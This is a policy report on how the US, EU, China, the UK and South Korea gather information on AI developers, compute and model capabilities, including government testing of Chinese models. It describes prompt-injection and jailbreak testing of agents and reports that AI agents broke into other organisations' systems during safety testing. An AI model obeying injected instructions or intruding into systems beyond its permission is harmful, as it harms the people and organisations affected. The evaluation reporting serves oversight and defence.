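American governments can already compel companies to disclose much of the information surrounding AI hardware. Utilities file returns, exporters apply for licences, and builders give local authorities the permit documents that Epoch AI relies on. Federal officials have less access to facts about the hardware itself, such as how many chips a domestic site holds, how fast its network is and who rents it. For these, they depend largely on what companies choose to reveal and what analysts publish or sell. The January 2024 survey may have supplied some of this information, but only from model developers.

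BIS could obtain the missing facts through an ordinary survey under section 705, without reviving the 2024 rule. Five companies own the five largest sites, so surveying even a few companies would cover a great deal of capacity. BIS could also ask those owners which developers they had turned away for lack of capacity, which satellite images and electricity records cannot show.

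## Finding out what the models can do

Officials can ask a company how many chips it owns, but someone has to test a model to learn what it can do. Officials can read the results of the developer's tests or run their own. BIS planned to read developers' results and made red-team testing one of the four topics in its proposed rule. Since President Trump revoked the order behind that rule in January 2025, the government has mostly run its own tests through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

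### What developers' results leave out

If red-team testers get a model to do something dangerous, such as write an attack on a piece of software, that is strong evidence that it has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a more skilled or patient tester might have succeeded. If testers make 30 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence), and an attacker who can try a thousand times would need a much lower rate to succeed.

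The effort testers make can change the result, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI had the model work as an agent handling email, calendar entries and documents, and hid instructions in that material meant to make the model work for an attacker. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, so a developer that ran only those could truthfully have reported a perfect score. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood fewer of those than the closed American models did.

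Developers also choose which results to publish. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but published no results on the model's cyberattack capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that Z.ai could not have trained for.

V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a similar case. According to CAISI (2026), on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, the model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its own benchmarks before seeing any results, found the model closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Officials who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought that China had almost caught up.

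These were advertising claims, whereas a company official would have had to certify answers to BIS. Certification discourages false figures, but it does not make a company run a test that might embarrass it, and the proposed regulation did not require a minimum set of tests. Two developers could have honestly reported results from different tests, and officials would have been unable to compare their models.

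Developers have information that outside testers lack. Their staff work with a model for months, see how it behaves during training, and can test versions they never release. Officials need a developer's own account to learn about accidents inside the company, even if such accounts are a poor basis for ranking models.

### What the government's own tests leave out

Even when government testers put the same questions to every model, the scores depend partly on how they run the tests. In its mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and the model scored 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the instructions, supporting software and amount of text that models may process differ.

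CAISI also left in place the safeguards that developers train into their models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them, so CAISI's safeguard results for GLM-5.2 are a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model.

Agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can pass such a test despite making a serious mistake along the way.

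CAISI's nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 covered cyberattack, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. None measured how reliably a model would work inside a radar or an aircraft, which matters to defence suppliers. BIS had cited such uses as a reason for collecting capability data.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it the tasks listed in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess American and foreign systems, the adoption of foreign AI and "the state of international AI competition". CAISI was therefore explicitly told to measure the country's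 competitive position, which BIS would have had to infer from answers about safety.

The administration's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI published the first, on three DeepSeek models, in autumn 2025. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a release from its parent agency, NIST. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

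CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows what each evaluation found about competition.

| Model | CAISI's evaluation | Performance | Price or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Autumn 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
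| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | In its first month, 10% of DeepSeek R1's downloads and under 5% of those of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months older | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months older; on cyber tasks, similar to Opus 4.6, about four months older | No price comparison |

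To estimate the lag, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is then:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts the abilities into a points scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI then looks for an American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one and counts the months between their release dates.

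The resulting lag depends on which abilities are counted. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, but the gap varied greatly between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5's scores. It scored 44% on CAISI's private software test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and 32% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71%. CAISI estimated the 32% from a sample of the tasks.

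Outsiders cannot fully check the comparison either, because CAISI keeps some of its tests secret so that developers cannot train on them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda. Lutnick did use the first evaluation politically, declaring in NIST's release that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also published findings that did not suit that message. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper than the most comparable American model, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks in advance, so there is little reason to think it adjusted its scores. Political pressure could more easily affect which evaluations it publishes.

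These findings help answer BIS's 2024 question of whether to support a specific type of model. In autumn 2025 an American model could match DeepSeek's best for less money, but by May 2026 the price advantage had mostly moved to DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because CAISI used different models and benchmarks each time. Still, it is consistent with the House Homeland Security Committee's conclusion in November that the country needed a competitive open-weight model.

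The adoption figures are less useful. CAISI counted downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A download counts the same whether a company uses it to serve a million customers or a student never runs the model.

### The order of 2 June 2026

CAISI could test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but it needed an American developer's agreement to examine a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since the Biden administration. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week.

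White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order, according to people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished. By then, Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had alarmed security officials.

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

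1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. **Access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
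4. **Partners.** The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 November and to everyone on 1 December, officials could have it from 2 October. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

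The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The government also cannot use them to demand a model from a developer that does not offer it.

A developer could stay below the compute threshold by copying the abilities of a larger model. The June order avoids this weakness by defining covered models by ability, so an efficient model with strong hacking skills could qualify however little computing power went into it. But the NSA can designate only models it knows about, whereas the BIS proposal would have required developers to report large training runs. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities. A model that made it much easier to produce a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground, although it would have met the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model.

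The order gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether existing federal grant programmes could pay applicants to develop AI that detects software flaws. Knowledge of models' cyber abilities could inform this type of support, though the order does not direct the budget office to use the benchmark results.

### What the August framework contains

On 3 August an official confirmed that the agencies had finished the framework on time. The White House briefed companies the next day but did not plan to publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It still had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings.

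According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. It excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

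Some companies knew more about the framework than others. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On the day of the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the companies had read an early draft but not the final version. Smaller developers knew even less. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

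That criticism has some merit on industrial policy grounds. A developer in the programme helps to choose which organisations receive its model early, and those organisations may become its customers. A developer outside the programme has no such opportunity and does not know how to qualify. The government has not published a count of covered models, so people outside government cannot judge whether the scheme favours established companies in practice.

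It is unclear who has joined. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese news report, wrote that more than ten companies attended the briefing, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Attending did not commit a company to anything. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described participants only as a select group that "may choose to participate".

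Leaving out open models means officials learn less before release about the type of model that the House committee later wanted the country to build. The omission does little harm once a model is out, since CAISI can download and test it, but by then nobody can recall the copies.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump turned to the companies' own controls. On 29 September he and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to:

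- controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent them from entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

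The accord is voluntary and does not set a common auditor or testing method. As described, it sends the auditors' reports to the board but does not require the company to share them with the government, so officials could know that a company had hired an auditor without knowing what the auditor had found. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

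An executive order of the same day told agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition by 28 November. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The definition could matter more than the name, because it could affect which companies are covered by any later reporting duty that uses the term.

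The Super Intelligence Force is meant to settle how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and leads it with three other officials. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and that its 120 days run from then. They would end on 12 February 2027, 11 days later than if they ran from Trump's announcement of the force on 4 October.

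Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and one of the force's vice chairs, is building a system through which developers would warn the government early of breaches, hacks, successful attempts to get round safeguards, and other problems. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting, and it is still unclear whether reporting will be compulsory. The force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These topics do not include whether the country has enough developers or the right types of model.

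On 3 December the force's members met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the White House's account of the companies' commitments:

- **By 31 December 2026**, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance with the accord.

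These deadlines cover the machinery of oversight. A company could meet all of them without disclosing a single test result.

### Voluntary access or compulsory answers

A developer that cooperates can show officials things that a questionnaire would miss. CAISI measured the full abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on versions that had some safeguards switched off and were not available to the public. A written summary of the developers' tests would have been less informative, and would not have let CAISI compare the American models directly with GLM-5.2. Section 705 lets officials inspect a company's property, but whether that includes running experiments on a model is untested.

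Voluntary agreements also avoid the legal dispute over the Defense Production Act. Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons were the hardest part of the BIS proposal to justify as a study of the industrial base, but if a developer agrees to them, the government does not have to persuade it that the law allows them. New tests can begin as soon as both sides are ready, without a public comment period or a final rule. Companies may welcome such testing. OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, praised the centre's ability to run sophisticated tests.

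But cooperation depends on the developer still seeing an advantage in it. A company whose model has performed badly, or which is racing a competitor to release, has the most reason to delay cooperating and may be the one that officials most need to hear from. Officials might not know that they were missing anything. The August framework also focuses on nearly finished models, but Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed break-ins during safety testing, according to Nolan. A review shortly before release could come too late to prevent such an accident.

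Good test results also have limited value if nobody has to act on them. In mid-June 2026, BIS used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took both models offline. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. The article attributes the decision to a contest for influence among the President's advisers and some business leaders. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case.

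These interventions make it hard to call the arrangement voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model poses a security risk. The lawyers on Mondaq likewise expected participation to become nearly compulsory in practice. If they are right, developers face pressure to hand over their models without the published duties, defined questions and criminal penalties for leaks that section 705 would provide. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and called for transparent rules in law.

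The government can also weaken the arrangement itself, as it has done at CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre still had no permanent leader and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with its findings, while others thought being closer to the President might bring it more prominence and money.

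CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Institute for Progress recommended at least $84 million. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic was spending $10 million on computing and infrastructure roughly every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. Even if a law obliged every developer to submit its models, a centre of this size might struggle to test them all.

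The loss of public reports has probably done the most damage to the use of capability data in industrial policy. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order. One more, on GLM-5.2, appeared on NIST's website, dated 8 July but including a share valuation from 17 July. CAISI continued to test models internally, so some officials may still have the results. But businesses choosing between Chinese and American models, and members of Congress considering whether to fund an alternative, lost their main public source of government comparisons.

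Most of that loss had nothing to do with whether developers cooperated. CAISI had tested the Chinese models by downloading them, and could still do so. Compulsory reporting would be more useful for models that CAISI cannot download, particularly American models that companies keep private or use only internally. Anthropic supports compulsory testing, and OpenAI wants Congress to set a national safety standard. A law could require every developer above some threshold to disclose that it has such a model and what the developer's own tests have found, and leave the more demanding experiments to agreements with CAISI. Officials would then know which models they had not tested. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

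## What the European Union, China, the United Kingdom and South Korea collect

Under the AI Act, a 2024 law, the European Union requires companies that offer a very large model in Europe to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. China requires a filing before a chatbot is released to the public, South Korea requires safety results for the largest models, and the United Kingdom relies on companies to share information voluntarily. Officials designed most of these arrangements for safety or content control, so they provide only part of the information needed to decide whether to fund a model.

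### The European duty to notify

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold BIS proposed, they presume that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and class it as posing a systemic risk, meaning it could do harm across the European market. The company in the earlier example, which trained on 30,000 chips for 90 days and finished just short of the American threshold, would have passed 10^25 operations after about ten days.

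Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, an annotated copy of that part of the law, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The company that decided on 21 April to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and started on 5 May, would have had to notify the Commission by 5 May, whereas BIS would have heard on 15 July.

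The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer did not report, or a smaller one that matches the most advanced models. This lets it catch some of the efficient models that a compute threshold misses, but officials have to notice them first. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

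The duty applies to companies that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based, so it covers an American or Chinese developer that sells access in Europe. It generally does not cover a European laboratory that trains a large model purely for research. Notifications therefore show who supplies Europe but are a poor guide to how many developers Europe has. Most companies that adapt someone else's model are also left out, because they become responsible for it only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the changes would have to use more than 10^25.

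The law's coverage before release is less clear. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A Commission official said officials would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian news report, suggests that this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. It could also affect notification, because a developer may know that a model will pass the threshold long before deciding whether to sell it in Europe.

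### What developers must write down

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The Commission sees this documentation only if it asks. *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, notes that a provider that doesn't know a model's energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources used. In such cases, officials could not use the energy and compute figures to check each other.

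Open-source models can be exempt from this documentation if they are free, are not classed as posing systemic risk, and have publicly available weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption spares small projects a burden, but it also means the Commission may know little about the training costs of smaller open models, which European businesses can adapt most easily and which a government might well want to support.

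Companies submit other documents through a secure platform to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list notifications, requests for reassessment, reports of serious incidents, and the safety frameworks and model reports that companies promise under a voluntary code of practice. A company that has not signed the code must explain how else it will comply. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

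The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it appears to have published neither the list nor a count of notifications. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, but its count is worldwide and relies on estimates. The Commission's own records may also be incomplete, because developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

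### The Commission's first questions

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows tests to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of scientific experts. Officials can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. The detailed rules for these tests, described in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August. Fines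 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and in serious cases the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model. BIS could have sought a fine of at most $10,000, but also a prison sentence, which the European rules do not include.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date must be closer, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. There were two sets of questions:

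- **Safety and security.** The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.
- **Copyright and training data.** It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These were companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

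News reports differ on what the figure of 30 refers to. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about safety and security, while Euractiv and Mondaq connect the figure to copyright. The figure therefore doesn't show how many developers have systemic-risk models. The Commission has not named the companies it wrote to. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

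The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may ignore a simple request about some AI systems covered by the Act, but under Article 91 a provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Euractiv also describes replying as compulsory, although the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not replying. Nobody has tested this. By November all the companies had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

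Compulsory reporting still left the Commission without some basic facts. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, including how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed. Both had already filed incident reports. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked complete information, had learned of some cases from the press, and suspected that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. If that suspicion is correct, companies may be unable to report some incidents because they have not noticed them.

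Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report cited by Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests. The AI Office has grown to handle the work, with 38 more staff by August, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

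None of the published questions concerned prices, spare capacity or shortages of money. Article 91 would make such questions hard to justify, because each must help to assess compliance. The Commission instead invites companies to volunteer this information. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reported that when the Commission asked who might build "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres with public backing, it received 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 countries. These responses show where companies want to build and what help they seek, but applicants for public money have reason to overstate demand.

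The European Union also collects hardware data under energy law. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy performance to a European database every year. This threshold is half that of the EIA's proposed American survey and low enough to include many data centres that run no AI.

### China's filings

China's rules apply to public services and have no compute threshold. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* with six other agencies in July 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The rules don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, however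 large the model is.

The security assessment has numerical pass marks. The February 2024 version, which China's cybersecurity standards committee drew up, required companies to do the following:

- have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable
- put at least 1,000 questions to the model, from a bank of 2,000 or more, and find at least 90% of its answers acceptable
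- show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

These tests are based on a list of risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of commercial rules. The results show officials whether a model stays within permitted speech, but not whether it writes good software or would work in a factory.

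Once a service is running, regulators can make the company explain the source, size and type of its training data, how it labelled the data, and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. A company that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws, or a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, regulators can suspend the service.

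Unlike the Commission, the CAC publishes lists that name each model, the company that filed it and its province, so anyone can count the companies. It announced that 302 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and that another 105 applications using an already filed model had registered with local offices. The national total was 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. In these totals, a specialised legal assistant counts the same as one of the country's most capable general models, and a developer that files three services is counted three times.

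The rules, counts and lists are official publications, but the CAC does not publish completed filing forms, so what companies write on them is less certain. Chinese law firms and filing agents say the form includes questions about the model's architecture and the computing resources used to train it. If they are right, the regulator has something close to a hardware survey of the country's AI developers, though nothing public shows that it uses the answers that way.

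Some Chinese cities and districts pay a bonus to companies whose models complete the national filing. Local officials can check the published list without seeing the companies' confidential answers. Companies earn the bonus when a model passes a content test, which is weak evidence that the model needed support or that China lacked a similar one.

### How China measures its computing capacity

Chinese ministries also publish the country's total computing capacity and use the figures directly in industrial policy. In October 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other agencies set a target of more than 300 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second) by 2025, with AI computing making up 35% of it.

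China's published totals for AI computing capacity are hard to interpret. The National Data Administration reported 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, and the industry ministry reported 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025. No country could build that much in six months, so the two agencies were almost certainly measuring differently. A difference in number format would be enough to explain the gap, because an H100 is about 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones. If the ministry's figure refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals roughly 800,000 H100s, a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates a single site, Colossus 2, will have in late 2026.

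The government's national capacity totals also do not show how many clusters are large enough to train a leading model, or whether anyone is using them. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that China's state planning agency was assessing data centres across the country after a building boom, and that many ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity. Industrial policy officials need this kind of finding because it suggests connecting existing machines to users before paying for more.

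### The United Kingdom's voluntary access

The United Kingdom has no compute threshold and does not require developers to report their models. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models when developers agree. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Developers can give the institute early versions of a model, and they can withdraw from an agreement without penalty.

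In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet let the institute test models before release, despite promises at a summit the previous autumn. By the end of that year the institute had tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, jointly with its American counterpart. In December 2025 it said it had tested more than 30 advanced models since its founding. It publishes some results and shares others only with the developer. Companies probably cooperate partly because the institute's budget, about eight times CAISI's, helps its staff find flaws that developers have missed.

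In the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK government said it planned to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. By September 2026 it had not introduced a bill or published a draft showing what it would make compulsory. It may fear discouraging investment or losing access that companies now give voluntarily.

Some British laws with other purposes also give the government information about AI companies. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain areas of AI. A deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer can be fined up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. Officials therefore learn who is buying AI companies, but only when there is a deal. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would cover data centres of at least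 1 MW, giving regulators more information about where the country's computing hardware is.

The British government knows more about AI businesses in general. A government study counted more than 5,800 AI companies in 2024 and estimated their revenue, employment and contribution to the economy. BIS left these figures out of its plans for AI developers. But the study draws largely on company websites, accounts and voluntary answers, and most of the companies use or adapt AI without training large models. For the few that train large models, the government depends on what they tell the institute.

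### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, both supports and regulates the AI industry and is administered by the Ministry of Science and ICT. Developers of the largest AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the ministry the results. The Act left the threshold for these systems to a decree, which set it at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious, wide-ranging risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

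The Korean press reported in January 2026 that, in the ministry's view, no Korean or foreign model yet met all these conditions. Epoch AI estimates that some models had exceeded 10^26 operations by then, so the other conditions must have excluded them. If the ministry still holds that view, its reporting power does not currently apply to any model.

Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local agent, who files the safety results for them, if they meet any of three thresholds: worldwide sales of 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI service sales of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The ministry sets the form and timing of the submissions.

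The penalties are small. Before the ministry can fine a company for failing to submit its results, it has to investigate and order a correction. During the investigation, it can demand documents and send officials to the company's premises. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000, but the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

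The Act also requires the ministry to carry out surveys and compile statistics on AI to help it plan and support the sector. The ministry had already sponsored an annual survey of AI companies covering sales, staff and difficulties in doing business. Officials could learn much more from this survey than from the safety submissions about which companies need help, and they could use it without looking at confidential safety test results.

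### The four kinds of information compared

| | European Union | China | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of developers** | Notified models above 10^25 operations, with no public list apparent | Published lists of filed services, with company names | Study of more than 5,800 AI companies, few of which train large models | Developers above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions, and an industry survey |
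| **Plans** | Notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold | Nothing in the filing until a service is ready for launch | Whatever developers choose to share | No advance notice of training |
| **Hardware** | Compute and energy per model on request, yearly energy reports from data centres | National totals, and possibly training hardware on the filing form | No count of AI clusters | Compute needed to apply the threshold |
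| **Capabilities** | Developers' tests and incident reports, with power to run official tests | Content tests with set pass marks | Official tests with developers' consent | Developers' risk assessments |
| **Main penalty** | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Suspension of the service | None for refusing a test | 30 million won for ignoring an order |
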